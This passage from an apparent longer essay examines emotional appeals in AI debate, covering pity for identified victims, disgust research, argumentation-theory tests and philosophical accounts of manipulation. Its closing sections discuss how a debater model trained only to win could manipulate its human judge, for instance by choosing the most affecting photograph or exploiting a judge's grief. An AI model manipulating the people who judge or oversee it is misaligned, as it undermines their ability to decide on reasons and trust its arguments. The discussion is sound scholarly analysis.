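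Even the earlier comparison may support B if it starts before anyone fell ill. At that point, a resident who didn't know whether they would need the drug or the vaccine had a better chance of survival under a policy of funding the programme, so the authority could offer that policy to everyone as being in their interest. A can answer that this may be no comfort to a child who was born with the disease and never had an equal chance of benefiting. This is a serious answer, but it relies on the child's history and wouldn't apply to every identified patient.

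A's argument is harder to defend when the choice is repeated. If the authority faces the same choice every month and always buys the drug, after ten years it will have saved 120 children and failed to prevent about 600 other deaths. Each decision favoured the person with the worst prospects at the time, but the policy made residents more likely to die.

Caspar Hare raises a stranger problem in "Obligations to Merely Statistical People" (2012). Sometimes there may be no fact about who would have survived if we had acted differently. A vaccination programme changes who infects whom, so even after an epidemic it may be impossible in principle to list the five people it would have saved. The programme would still have meant five fewer deaths, so it would be odd to forgo it on the grounds that only particular people can have objections and nobody seems to be in a position to object.

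Concentrated risk may therefore give A a moral reason, but a limited one. It could reasonably decide between saving one child and preventing one statistical death, since the authority must choose somehow. It is much less plausible that concentrated risk always outweighs five deaths. Daniels argued in "Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims" (2012) that reasonable people can disagree about how much weight it deserves, and no study of donations can settle that disagreement.

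### What in the child's story is a reason

A's story includes the diagnosis, the parents, the school place and the child's name. The diagnosis is relevant if it shows that the risk is concentrated on this child, who will almost certainly die without the drug and probably survive with it. It would also matter if the authority had promised the treatment or caused the illness through its own mistake, because it might then owe the child something it doesn't owe the other residents.

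The parents' grief is a real harm, and a judge is right to care about it. But people who die of infections also leave families behind, so grief doesn't favour the drug unless A can show that this family would suffer unusually. Similarly, if A argues that a child has more years to lose, the judge needs to know whom the vaccine would protect. If it mainly protects babies, the argument favours B.

The school place makes the child's future easier to imagine, but this child is not the only one with a future. The name and photograph help show that the patient exists, but otherwise they only make the appeal more forceful. A may still use such details to help the judge understand what death would take away, but they become misleading when the judge treats them as reasons to favour the child.

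B can also ask A how many statistical deaths would outweigh the child's death. If A says that concentrated risk justifies accepting five statistical deaths but not fifty, the judge can assess that claim. If the judge would choose the drug no matter how many people the programme saved, that choice more likely reflects insensitivity to numbers than a belief that the child has a somewhat stronger claim.

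## Disgust as a moral reason

Pity for the sick child concerns someone's suffering, but disgust often concerns things that have nothing to do with right and wrong, such as mould, vomit or a cockroach in a glass of juice. People also say they are disgusted by incest and cruelty, and some writers think disgust in such cases can reveal a wrong that no argument fully explains. Others think disgust should carry no weight in moral or legal debate.

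### Kass's argument from repugnance

In 1997, after scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep named Dolly, the bioethicist Leon Kass called for a ban on human cloning in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay in The New Republic. He admitted that revulsion is not an argument, but he held that in crucial cases "repugnance is the emotional expression of deep wisdom". His reasoning is roughly this:

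1. People are right to condemn father-daughter incest, sex with animals, mutilating a corpse, eating human flesh, rape and murder, although nobody can give an argument that fully accounts for their horror.
2. In such cases, people feel revulsion because they grasp, without argument, that the act violates something they rightly hold dear.
3. People feel a similar revulsion at human cloning.
4. So they have good reason to think human cloning is wrong, even if they can't fully say why.

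The blog post *How Wise Is Repugnance?* points out that Kass's position is a general ethical one, though its immediate aim is a ban on cloning. If Kass is right, a debater could win a moral argument by making the judge feel disgust and then declining to explain what is wrong.

In *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies*, a chapter of *Hiding from Humanity*, Nussbaum (2004) doubts premise 1 because most of Kass's examples have obvious victims. Rape and murder harm people, a child can't consent to sex with her father, and sex with animals usually causes them pain. Eating human flesh involves either killing someone or mutilating a corpse. Only mutilating a corpse lacks an obvious victim, and she thinks we should argue about that case instead of assuming that our repugnance is wise. Kass could reply that these reasons don't capture the full horror of the acts. They may not, but they can still justify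 condemning them.

She also presents Kass with a dilemma. Many people have felt disgust at Jews, at mixed-race couples and at disabled people in public places. If Kass calls this disgust wise, his view is monstrous. If he says it was not, he needs a way to tell wise disgust from foolish disgust, and he doesn't offer one. Any such test would probably have to refer to what is wrong with the act, so the debater might as well argue about that directly.

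### What disgust is about

Nussbaum objects mainly to premise 2. She draws on the psychologist Paul Rozin, who found that disgust depends on the idea of contamination. Rozin had people sniff two vials of the same substance, telling them one contained cheese and the other faeces. They usually liked the smell they took for cheese and found the other repellent. People also refused to eat sterilized cockroaches, or fudge shaped like dog faeces, though they knew neither would hurt them.

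From this she argues that to feel disgust at something is to see it as a contaminant that would debase anyone who came into contact with it. She holds that people fear the contaminant because it reminds them that they are animals who will die and decay. Whether something reminds us of this has no bearing on whether it wrongs anyone, so disgust is not evidence of a wrong. She adds that the same fear leads dominant groups to describe others as slimy, smelly or diseased, so as to place those people between themselves and the animals. Her claim about the fear of mortality is speculative, but the objection depends only on the claim about contamination.

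In *Yuck!* (2011), the philosopher Daniel Kelly reached a similar conclusion from the evolution of disgust. He argued that disgust combines two older defences, one against poisonous food and one against infection. Like fear, both react to slight evidence, because a false alarm does little harm. Human groups later used disgust to enforce their norms and mark themselves off from outsiders, but it still starts easily, is hard to reverse and makes people seem tainted. Kelly concluded that we should not treat it as a guide to right and wrong.

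Researchers disagree about how disgust evolved. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) describes one theory that disgust grew out of the rejection of bitter tastes and another that it evolved to avoid disease. A variant of the disease theory adds that people came to use disgust to coordinate punishment of those who break a group's norms. This would give disgust a social function, but the norms could be good or bad. The origins of disgust don't settle whether it is a reliable moral guide, since people read reliably with eyes that did not evolve for reading. Kelly's argument is strongest where it relies on how disgust works now, and Rozin's cockroach experiments are better evidence of that than any account of prehistory.

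Alexandra Plakias defends a limited role for disgust in "The Response Model of Moral Disgust" (2018). She agrees that disgust presents things as contaminating, but she thinks wrongs can be contaminating too. When people see others break a norm and get away with it, they may start breaking it too. If one passenger jumps the ticket barrier and a dozen follow, the first passenger's conduct has spread. Disgust can therefore be a fitting response to a violation that threatens to weaken a norm.

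Plakias thinks "contaminating" can correctly describe a moral wrong, and Nussbaum disagrees. Nussbaum considers disgust at corrupt politicians, which might seem to support Plakias's view, and replies that it makes people want to be rid of the politicians, whereas anger makes them want to put things right. But this objection is about the effects of disgust, and disgust could be a fitting response even if its effects are harmful.

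Plakias's defence gives Kass little help, however. On her view, disgust responds to the breaking of a norm, and someone still has to show that the norm is worth keeping. Interracial marriages also broke a norm, and one marriage may well have encouraged others. The premise that matters for the judge in an AI debate is therefore Kass's claim that disgust detects violations of things people *rightly* value. Nussbaum and Kelly deny this claim, and Plakias's defence doesn't depend on it.

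### Disgust from an unrelated source

Psychologists have mostly studied *incidental* disgust, which comes from something unrelated to the act a person is judging, rather than *integral* disgust, which comes from the act itself. A juror might be unaffected by a foul smell in the courtroom and still condemn a defendant for his disfigured face. Another juror might judge more harshly because of the smell, yet be responding to something important when the evidence disgusts her. Experiments with smells can therefore show whether incidental disgust affects moral judgment, but not how often integral disgust is a response to a real wrong.

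Early experiments suggested that disgust from unrelated sources substantially affects moral judgment. In one, people learned under hypnosis to feel disgust at an ordinary word such as "often", and then judged misdeeds more harshly when the description contained the word. Other experimenters induced disgust with a filthy desk, a spray that smells of flatulence, or the scene in the film *Trainspotting* in which an addict searches a revolting public toilet.

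Landy and Goodwin combined 50 such studies, including 19 unpublished ones. On average, disgust made moral judgments slightly harsher, by *d* = 0.11, or about a ninth of a standard deviation, which accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in people's judgments. The average was 0.17 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones. When they used a statistical method to fill in studies that seemed to be missing from the published set, the estimate fell to −0.01, which means no effect.

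Even 0.11 may overstate disgust's effect. Landy and Goodwin point out that someone seated at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter, and that viewers may disapprove of the addict as well as find the toilet disgusting. Either annoyance or disapproval could make later judgments harsher, even if disgust has no effect. Asking people to imagine or remember something disgusting had almost no effect, which is mildly reassuring because debaters can use only words.

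Smells and tastes had the largest effects, partly because of a 2011 experiment by Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz. They gave 57 people a bitter, sweet or neutral drink and asked them to judge six misdeeds. Those who had the bitter drink judged most harshly. In *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in 11 studies with 1,137 people and found little or no support for the original claim. The combined effects were smaller than the original ones, and the range of plausible values always included zero. In one analysis, people judged more harshly after the bitter drink than after the neutral one, but not than after the sweet one.

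*The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* also reports no direct effect, in two samples totalling 1,412 people. Matsuo, Mukai and Taknaka (2023), in *The null effect of recalling an experience to elicit disgust*, found no effect among 498 people in Japan, but their writing task did not make participants more disgusted, so their result is weak evidence about what disgust does. An experiment needs roughly 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11, so none of these studies can rule out an effect that small.

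In a newer meta-analysis, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025) reach a different conclusion. They estimate an effect of 0.40 from 101 studies and found little sign of publication bias, but 49 of those studies were correlational, and they included only published work. For temporary feelings of disgust, rather than a lasting tendency to feel it, they estimate 0.30 from 61 studies, at least nine of which must have been correlational. They found no effect (−0.03, from eight studies) when the disgust had no particular target and people judged someone else's conduct, but an effect of 0.68 when the disgust was directed at other people. That pattern could mean that disgust matters only when it has a target, or that disapproval of the target produced the effect, as Landy and Goodwin suspected. Overall, the evidence gives little reason to fear that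 unrelated disgust, such as from a bad smell, will decide a moral debate.

### People who are easily disgusted

People who are easily disgusted also tend to be quicker to condemn. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found an average correlation of *r* = .23, a modest association that accounts for about 5% of the variation.

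The correlation between disgust sensitivity and moral condemnation doesn't establish that disgust causes the condemnation. Landy and Goodwin suggest that causation may run the other way, because someone who is strict about rules will notice more unwashed bodies and uncollected dog mess. A third factor, such as political conservatism, could also produce both, though van Leeuwen, Dukes and colleagues report in *Disgust sensitivity relates to moral foundations independent of political ideology* that ideology does not explain the link. The link may also not be specific to disgust. According to *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* (2017), sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts moral judgments, and people who are easily disgusted give more extreme ratings of competence and beauty too.

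Kayyal, Pochedly and colleagues (2015), in *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, come closer to testing integral disgust. Across 40 scenarios, the more immoral an act seemed, the more negative emotion people reported, especially anger. With anger controlled for, disgust was only weakly linked to immorality (*r* = .22). In a second study with 22 scenarios, people tended to report disgust when a scenario implied blood, semen or another possible source of infection, and rarely otherwise, whether or not the act was immoral. The researchers suspect that people often say "disgusting" when they mean that an act angers them. Other psychologists still think disgust has a special connection with sexual and religious offences, and *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* describes that debate as unresolved.

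### Composting the dead

Suppose an AI debate is about whether a state should allow human composting, as Washington has since 2019. Staff lay the body in a closed vessel with wood chips and straw, and microbes turn it into soil over several weeks. The debater who opposes allowing it asks the judge to picture her mother's face softening in warm, wet straw until nobody could recognize it.

This only describes decay. The bill's defender can reply that the same thing happens in a coffin, more slowly and out of sight. If decay counted against composting, it would count equally against burial, which the opponent accepts. The description therefore gives the judge no reason to forbid composting while allowing burial.

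Now suppose the opponent says that the bill would let companies mix the remains of several people and sell the soil by the bag without asking their families. This may also disgust the judge, but the opponent has identified a wrong, which is that companies would treat the dead as raw material. The defender can answer the objection, perhaps by pointing to a clause that requires separate vessels and written consent. The objection also doesn't depend on disgust at rot, because it would apply to a crematorium that mixed people's ashes and sold them as fertilizer, even though ashes are dry and clean.

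Some appeals are harder to classify. When New York was considering human composting, the state's Catholic Conference objected that a process suited to vegetable scraps isn't necessarily suited to human bodies. The objection gets part of its force from the thought of a kitchen bin. But it also suggests a claim the speaker could defend, that a community shows disrespect when it disposes of people like rubbish. A defender of composting might reply that the meaning of a funeral depends on what mourners do and intend, and that a family who plant a tree in the soil are not throwing anyone away. The judge's disgust has then helped raise a real question, as Brady thinks emotions do, but the debaters have to answer it with reasons.

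Finally, suppose the bill requires consent, separate vessels and a ceremony, and the judge still recoils. Kass would say the feeling may be wise. But rotting flesh disgusts nearly everyone, so the judge would probably recoil whether or not composting was wrong. If the chance of feeling disgust is, say, 90% in either case, feeling it should not change the judge's opinion.

### Whether disgust needs a stricter rule

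One reason to treat disgust more strictly than anger or pity is that opponents can't argue with it. Anger rests on the belief that someone has done wrong, and an opponent can show that the harm never happened or that somebody else caused it. Nussbaum asks how anyone could persuade a person who doesn't mind bats that bats are disgusting. A speaker could only describe the wet mouth and the rodent-like body, and would have nothing more to say if those had no effect. Her political example is Amendment 2, a Colorado measure against gay rights whose supporters circulated pamphlets claiming that gay men ate faeces and drank blood. In court, the measure's defenders talked about "special rights" instead, and the other side brought up the pamphlets.

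But pity and anger have misled people too. People have pitied one child and overlooked thousands, and Nussbaum herself notes that slavery did not seem wrong to most of those who practised it. The experiments also do not show that disgust has an unusually strong effect on moral judgments. A ban on disgusting descriptions would also exclude relevant facts. In 1995 a court in Massachusetts found that a prison had violated its inmates' rights, mainly because chemical toilets regularly overflowed where inmates could not escape the sight and smell. The disgust was part of the harm, and the prisoners could hardly have explained their complaint without describing the conditions.

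The rule for how much disgust counts should therefore be stricter than the rule for pity or anger, but the limits on what a debater may describe should be no stricter. Anyone who appeals to disgust should have to say who is wronged and how. Once both sides have addressed that claim, the judge should give no weight to any disgust that remains. Pity and anger can reasonably keep a little weight at that point because they respond to suffering and injury, which matter morally in themselves, unlike the decay that disgust responds to.

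## Tests of the appeal itself: fit, proportion and openness to question

Asking who is wronged, and how, does little to restrain appeals to pity or anger, because these usually involve a victim. Debater A can say exactly who will suffer if the authority refuses to buy the drug, and may be right. The judge needs another way to tell whether the appeal is fair. Argumentation theorists, who study how people give and assess reasons in ordinary speech, have proposed several tests.

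Logicians long treated emotion itself as the fault in emotional appeals. *Appeal to the Angry Emotions* (Brinton, 1988) traces this prejudice to Antoine Arnauld's *The Art of Thinking* (1662). Irving Copi's widely used modern textbook called the appeal to pity a fallacy only when the conclusion concerns a question of fact. This implies that some appeals to pity are legitimate, but Copi still listed the appeal among the fallacies and did not explain how to recognize a legitimate one.

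### Giving reasons for a feeling

Brinton thinks a speaker can argue for an emotion, because emotions depend on beliefs. Aristotle described pity as pain at a serious harm that happens to someone who doesn't deserve it, and that we might expect to happen to ourselves or our friends. A speaker who gives an audience reason to believe these things has given it grounds for pity, and Brinton counts this as an argument with the feeling as its conclusion. The argument fails if the speaker's claims are false, if they don't justify the emotion, or if they justify only a milder emotion than the speaker wants to arouse.

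One of Brinton's examples is a speech in Thucydides' history of the Peloponnesian War. The city of Mytilene had revolted against Athens and lost, and the Athenian politician Cleon wanted to put all its adult men to death. To keep the Athenians angry, he argued that Mytilene had its own government and warships and had been treated considerately, so its revolt was unprovoked aggression. If that was true, some anger was probably justified. It is less clear that the facts justified as much anger as Cleon wanted. Brinton also notes that someone could accept that the anger was justified and still object to the massacre.

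A's story does well by these standards. The child has done nothing to deserve the illness, and a death is serious enough to justify strong pity. But B can agree that the judge should pity the child. As in Cleon's speech, getting from the emotion to the action takes a further step, and A and B disagree about that step.

The test also applies to only one emotion at a time. A judge might feel the right amount of pity for the child and far too little for the five people the vaccination programme would save. The judge could then decide wrongly even though A had aroused no excessive feeling. A judge who uses proportion as a test therefore has to check for emotions that are missing or too weak, as well as those that are too strong.

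### Whether the appeal suits the discussion

According to Thucydides, Cleon's opponent, Diodotus, objected that Cleon's anger, however well founded, was relevant to a different question. He told the Athenians that they were an assembly deciding what would be useful to Athens, not a law court deciding what Mytilene deserved. If they killed everyone, he argued, the next city to revolt would never surrender. He did not try to show that Mytilene was innocent, and the Athenians narrowly sided with him.

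In *The Place of Emotion in Argument*, Walton (1992) turned objections of this sort into a general test. He held that appeals to emotion are not fallacious in themselves, and that critics should judge them by whether they contribute to the kind of dialogue under way. A union's threat to strike is normal in a negotiation but would be irrelevant in an inquiry into why a boiler exploded, because it is not evidence of the cause.

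A moral debate usually mixes several kinds of dialogue. When A and B argue about how often the drug works, they are conducting an inquiry, and the parents' hopes have no bearing on it. But the judge needs to know what the child stands to lose when they deliberate about what the authority should do. The test would rule out A telling the story in reply to a question about the drug's success rate. Once the debate reaches the moral question, nearly any story about someone affected is relevant, and the test excludes very little. *Shaming into Argumentation* (2006) makes the related objection that the type of dialogue is too narrow a context, because critics need to know more about the circumstances to tell whether an emotion is in proportion.

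### Words that assume the answer

An emotional appeal can consist of a single word. Suppose A says that if the authority funds the programme, it will be "abandoning" the child. *The Argumentative Structure of Persuasive Definitions* (Macagno and Walton, 2008) explains the force of such words by two inferences. Here, the speaker classifies the decision as abandonment, and the audience then applies a value it already holds, that abandoning people is wrong. Macagno and Walton (2019) trace the risk of manipulation partly to what emotive words presuppose. We don't usually say that someone has abandoned a person they had no responsibility for. A judge who adopts A's word may therefore have accepted, without argument, that the authority had a special responsibility for this child.

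Macagno and Walton (2010), in *The Argumentative Uses of Emotive Language*, hold that emotive language can reasonably support an argument about values as long as it stays open to critical questions. B could ask what makes the decision an abandonment, and whether buying the drug would abandon the other five in the same sense. A might reply that the authority had promised the family treatment, and the judge could then weigh that promise. But if A replies that only a monster would quibble over words at such a time, A is trying to shut down the question without answering it.

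This test suits debate well because an opponent is there to ask questions. But the judge can't apply it to A's speech alone, since much depends on how A responds to a challenge. A bad appeal may also pass because B didn't think of the right question.

### Conclusions that only seem justified

Shiyang Yu has proposed a more demanding standard. Yu defines an appeal to emotion as fallacious if "its conclusion only appears to be justified ..." (quoted in Chen and Eger 2026, *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation*). Yu distinguishes two paths from a speaker's premises to the conclusion, one logical and one that goes through an emotion. On this account, a critic should assess each path separately and then combine the results.

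Emotion can make a bad argument look better. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2026) had AI models add emotional appeals to fallacious arguments without changing their logical structure. People became worse at spotting the fallacies. Their F1 score, which accounts for both missed fallacies and false alarms, fell by 14.5% on average.

By Yu's standard, A's story is fallacious if it persuades the judge and A has no other reason to offer, because pity for one child doesn't justify letting five other people die. If A adds that the child's risk is concentrated, and this does outweigh five statistical deaths, the conclusion is justified and the same story does no harm. Yu's definition plausibly explains what is wrong with a bad appeal, but it gives a judge little help in recognizing one, because the judge must first work out whether the drug is justified.

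The tests disagree about even short extracts from A's speech:

| Test | A tells the child's story, all of it true | A says the authority would be "abandoning" the child |
|---|---|---|
| Brinton: do the facts justify the emotion and its strength? | Passes, as an argument for pity | Fails, as an argument for indignation, unless the authority owed the child the drug |
| Walton: is the appeal relevant to this kind of dialogue? | Passes if the question is what to do, fails if it is whether the drug works | Same as for the story |
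| Macagno and Walton: can the opponent question it? | Passes if A answers questions about the story and its relevance | Passes only if A defends the word when B challenges it |
| Yu: is the conclusion really justified? | Fails if the story is A's only reason for buying the drug | Fails unless the authority had a duty to the child that outweighs five deaths |

The story can pass Brinton's test and fail Yu's because Brinton assesses the case for feeling pity, while Yu assesses the case for buying the drug. A could exploit this difference by getting the judge to agree that the pity is right and then arguing as if that settled what to do.

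### How people rate emotional appeals

These tests come from theorists, but Chen and Eger asked ordinary people to apply similar criteria. As far as the two researchers know, their dataset is the first on whether emotional appeals are justified. It contains 1,176 pairs, each made up of a short argument and a passage of context. The material came from British parliamentary debates of 2025 and from claims about everyday controversies in Wikipedia. In half the pairs, an AI model had rewritten a neutral argument to make it emotional, and in half, a model had altered the context, for instance by making the source less reliable or the harm less severe.

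Raters scored each pair on four criteria:

- *Logical support.* Does the context support what the argument claims?
- *Fit.* Is this the right type of emotion for the situation?
- *Proportion.* Does the strength of the appeal match how serious the context shows the situation to be?
- *Acceptability.* Is the appeal acceptable under social and cultural norms?

They also rated how justified each appeal was overall, from 1 to 5. One argument said that animal research must stop because it subjects animals to agonizing pain, suffering and death. It scored 5 when it accompanied a passage about a test in which researchers pump a substance into animals' stomachs until they die, and 1 when the passage reported only mild discomfort and a temporary loss of appetite. The argument's wording was the same in both cases, so the raters were responding to the grounds for the pity, as Brinton thinks they should.

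Chen and Eger then estimated how strongly each criterion was associated with the overall score, with the other three held constant. The coefficient was largest for acceptability (.399), followed by proportion (.301), fit (.165) and logical support (.097). The pattern varied by emotion. For appeals to anger, the coefficient was .602 for acceptability and only .137 for proportion. For appeals to guilt, it was .502 for proportion and almost zero for acceptability. Chen and Eger suggest that people want evidence of blame before they accept that someone should feel guilty.

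The criteria tended to rise and fall together, so these figures can't cleanly separate their effects. For example, people will often also find an appeal improper if it seems out of proportion.

Raters did not generally penalize strong appeals. Chen and Eger compared 893 pairs of arguments that shared a context but differed in emotional strength. The stronger appeal received the lower score in only 20.7% of them. In the rest, it scored higher or tied, and there may have been many ties.

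Two arguments about migrants who arrive by sea show how a stronger appeal can do better. Both appealed to fear, and both came with a passage in which a lifeboat charity recalled rescuing children with chemical burns from leaked petrol and others too frozen to walk. One argument, which scored 1, included a question about how long it would be before the security of every town was compromised. The other included a call to end "these dangerous crossings", and it scored 4 even though raters judged it the stronger appeal. The passage describes danger to the people in the boats but no danger to towns.

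### What the raters were told

Chen and Eger say the coefficient for logical support is small because most contexts supported the argument, so logical support varied little. Their instructions may also have weakened the association, because they told raters to base the overall score on fit, proportion and acceptability, and did not include logical support. The small coefficient therefore doesn't show that people hardly care whether an emotional argument makes sense.

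The instructions cast doubt on another result. When the context was neutral or opposed the argument, the average overall score was still between 2.42 and 2.72. Chen and Eger conclude that people may find an appeal partly justified even without logical support. But they had advised raters that a socially acceptable appeal should often get 2 or 3 when the context strongly contradicts the argument, so the raters may have been following this advice.

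The raters also disagreed with one another. Five people rated each batch of about 20 pairs, and Chen and Eger kept the three whose overall scores best matched the others'. Even among those three, the correlation between two raters' overall scores averaged only .39, and all three gave the same score to about 13% of pairs. Discarding the least typical raters removes careless ones, but it can also remove thoughtful people with unusual moral views. All the raters were graduates and native English speakers in Britain or the United States.

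Above all, the scores measure whether an appeal seems justified to raters. If added emotion can hide a fallacy, some appeals will score well because they misled the raters. A developer who trained debaters to earn high scores might then reward appeals that are illegitimate by Yu's definition. The developer also couldn't easily use an AI model as the rater, because the two models Chen and Eger tried matched human scores only weakly.

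### Angry reformers

The weight that raters gave to acceptability is a particular problem for moral debate. Many moral arguments are about whether a social norm is wrong, and a speaker who attacks a norm may have to arouse feelings that the norm discourages. If the judge treats an appeal as fair only when it is socially acceptable, the norm's defender has an advantage before anyone examines the reasons.

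American abolitionists faced this difficulty. In December 1835 President Andrew Jackson complained to Congress of "inflammatory appeals" to the passions of slaves, and asked for a law to keep publications containing them out of the Southern mail. *A Normative Pragmatic Perspective on Appealing to Emotions in Argumentation* (Manolescu, 2006) discusses a speech that Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, gave in Rochester, New York, on 5 July 1852. Douglass called the nation's celebration of its liberty a sham. He also answered critics who claimed to want abolitionists to succeed but said they would make a better impression if they argued more and denounced less. He said that arguing that people have a right to freedom would insult his listeners' understanding, and that the moment required "scorching irony".

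Manolescu judges an emotional appeal by whether it fits the rest of the speech and the occasion, given what the audience expects. Douglass passes because an anti-slavery society had invited him, he had announced that he would use severe language, and attacks on American hypocrisy may already have been common in abolitionists' Fourth of July speeches. But Fourth of July speeches typically praised American ideals, so the same words would probably have failed the test before an ordinary holiday crowd, even though slavery would have been just as unjust.

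She also explains that such an appeal puts pressure on an audience, because listeners who deny that there is anything to be ashamed of risk being criticized as blind to what Douglass has described. She may be right, but a risk of criticism isn't evidence that a claim is correct, since listeners at a pro-slavery meeting ran a similar risk if they failed to applaud.

Brinton's test works better here. He discusses an 1846 speech in which Douglass described American slavery to a British audience to arouse indignation against slaveholders. By Brinton's standard, the legitimacy of the appeal depends on whether the things Douglass described had happened and whether they justified so much indignation. An audience's surprise at such anger doesn't count against the appeal.

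Convention can still affect how people apply this test. Brinton accepts that applying it involves moral theory. Someone who believed that slaves had no rights could accept every fact and still deny that indignation was justified. But they would at least have to state that belief, and Douglass could then argue against it.

Convention can also affect which facts people accept. Chen and Eger's raters could give a reason when they thought an appeal out of proportion. The appeals they faulted for an unreliable source scored lower for proportion, on average, than those they faulted for exaggerating how large or how near in time a harm was. Scoring them lower is reasonable if raters can tell which sources are reliable. But Southern courts generally refused to hear black witnesses against white people, and some of Douglass's listeners doubted that so eloquent a man had ever been a slave. He replied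 by publishing names and places in his 1845 autobiography. In *American Slavery As It Is* (1839), Theodore Weld had reprinted notices from Southern newspapers in which slaveholders described the scars and brands of people who had run away, evidence that readers who distrusted former slaves could hardly dismiss.

A defender of the acceptability criterion could say that reformers often appeal to feelings that are already respectable. Few people in 1852 thought it improper to pity a child taken from its mother, and Douglass, like many abolitionist writers, asked audiences to extend such feelings to enslaved people, whom they had left out. But raters would have to decide whether such feelings were acceptable when directed at enslaved people, and many white Americans of the time would have said they were not.

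Chen and Eger's criterion covers more than convention. They asked raters to consider whether an emotion was excessive or unfair in the circumstances, so some scores may express moral judgments that the raters would defend. Chen and Eger warn against treating the scores as universal standards. Still, a judge who rejects a feeling as unfitting merely because it is improper commits the moralistic fallacy.

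Breaking a norm doesn't make an appeal fair either. Pamphleteers who stirred up hatred of immigrants also offended respectable opinion, and the judge should ask them for their grounds just as it should ask Douglass for his.

In the health authority's debate, the acceptability criterion would favour A. Pity for a sick child is a highly respectable feeling, but B would sound odd asking the judge to be indignant on behalf of five people nobody can name. That appeal would sound odd only because people rarely hear appeals like it. B would still have to show that the programme would prevent five deaths and that the authority would wrong those people by choosing the drug.

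## Manipulation, and what happens when a debater searches for the most moving case

The judge can ask whether the facts justify pity, and how much, without knowing why A chose that story. People who complain of manipulation often object to the choice itself. They may agree that everything the speaker said was true and that some pity was right, and still feel used. Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, and their accounts differ even more when the speaker is an AI system trained to win.

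### Four accounts of manipulation

On the most familiar account, an influence is manipulative when it bypasses a person's reason, changing what they believe or do without engaging their ability to weigh considerations. An effective subliminal advertisement would be a clear example. Emotional appeals are harder to classify, because if Cowan and Milona are right that emotions can be evidence, a speaker who arouses pity may be giving the judge something to weigh. Moti Gorin also argued in "Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?" (2014) that manipulators sometimes leave their targets' ability to reason intact.

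In "Manipulative Actions" (1996), Robert Noggle focused on the speaker instead. He held that to manipulate people is to try to make their beliefs, desires or feelings fall short of the standards that the manipulator thinks they should meet. Iago manipulates Othello because he stirs up jealousy that he knows to be baseless. A friend who made Othello jealous because she sincerely thought Desdemona was unfaithful would be wrong about Desdemona, but she wouldn't be manipulating him.

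In "Online Manipulation" (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weak points in how someone makes decisions. One of their examples was a report that Facebook had told advertisers it could identify when teenagers felt insecure. A teenager who saw an advertisement targeted this way would not know why it had appeared at that moment.

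Michael Klenk argues in "(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless" (2022) that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. He thinks manipulators choose a method because it will work and are indifferent to whether it reveals any reason to the other person. They need not think that the belief or feeling they produce is faulty.

### A photograph, an invented patient and a bereaved judge

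Suppose the family has forty photographs of the sick child, all genuine, and A shows the judge the most affecting one, in which the child is asleep in a hospital corridor with a school bag for a pillow. Whether this bypasses the judge's reason depends on whether the picture helps the judge grasp how ill the child is or the judge is simply responding to the school bag. Noggle would ask whether A thinks the judge will feel more pity than the facts warrant. Susser and his co-authors would have to decide whether anything is hidden, since the photograph is in plain view but the other thirty-nine are not. Klenk would ask why A picked it, since the same photograph with the same effect could be fair or manipulative. The choice was fair if A wanted to show what the illness does to the child, but manipulative if A only wanted the picture that would move the judge most.

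Suppose A invents a patient who died last year after the authority refused to buy the same drug. This is clearly manipulation on three of the accounts, because A knows the story is false, hides that fact and isn't trying to reveal a real reason. It is harder to call it manipulation on the first account, because a judge can reason faultlessly from a false premise. Defenders of that account can say that the appeal is wrong because it is deceptive, even if it isn't manipulative. For AI debate this is the least worrying of the three appeals, because B has a lie to expose.

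Every word of the third appeal is true. The judge's brother died last month, and A, who has learned of this, tells the judge about the sick child's brother, who sits by the bed at night and reads aloud. Without further information, this counts as manipulation only on Klenk's account, provided A chose the story because it would work on this judge, though many people would call it the clearest case of the three. The judge's grief may overwhelm their reasoning, but it may also help them understand what a death does to a family. A zealot who thought that everyone should feel such a loss as keenly as the judge does would not be manipulating anyone by Noggle's standard. A could escape the charge of hidden influence by telling the judge, "You buried your brother last month, so you know what this boy is facing," but that would probably be crueller.

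### A speaker trained to win

Noggle's account depends on what the speaker considers a proper belief or feeling, and it is unclear what would count as a language model's standard for how much pity a judge should feel. Carro and colleagues' measure of a model's prior view could stand in for a belief about the drug, but it doesn't cover feelings. Developers could ask the model to rate how much pity the facts warrant, but rewording a question can change a model's moral judgments, and training a model to win might change its ratings too.

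Noggle's account also gives an odd result when experimenters assign the sides. If a model already favours the vaccination programme but has to argue for the drug, it is trying to make the judge believe something it seems to reject. By Noggle's standard, even its most scrupulous argument would then look manipulative, while a tear-jerking speech for the programme might not.

The criterion of hidden influence is easier to apply, because it depends on what the judge can see. The judge knows that A is trying to win but not which habits of speech helped A win in training, and the developers may not know either. Much of A's influence could therefore be hidden without anyone intending to hide it, whereas Susser and his co-authors had deliberate concealment in mind.

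The training incentive closely matches the indifference Klenk describes. A gets the same reward whether the judge saw a reason to buy the drug or merely gave in to a feeling, and training strengthens whatever tended to come before a win. This is true whether or not the model has any state of mind. But if judges mostly respond to reasons, a debater will still win by giving good arguments, which is what Irving and colleagues hoped for when they proposed the procedure. Applied strictly, Klenk's account might class even a sound argument as manipulative if A offered it only because such arguments win, and many barristers would be manipulative by the same test. The verdict also depends on whether we regard the model or its developers as the source of the influence, since the developers set up the debate because they do care about reasons.

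A developer can therefore use indifference to explain why a debater trained only on wins may come to use whatever moves people, but a judge can't use it to tell A's good appeals from the bad ones.

### What developers tell their models

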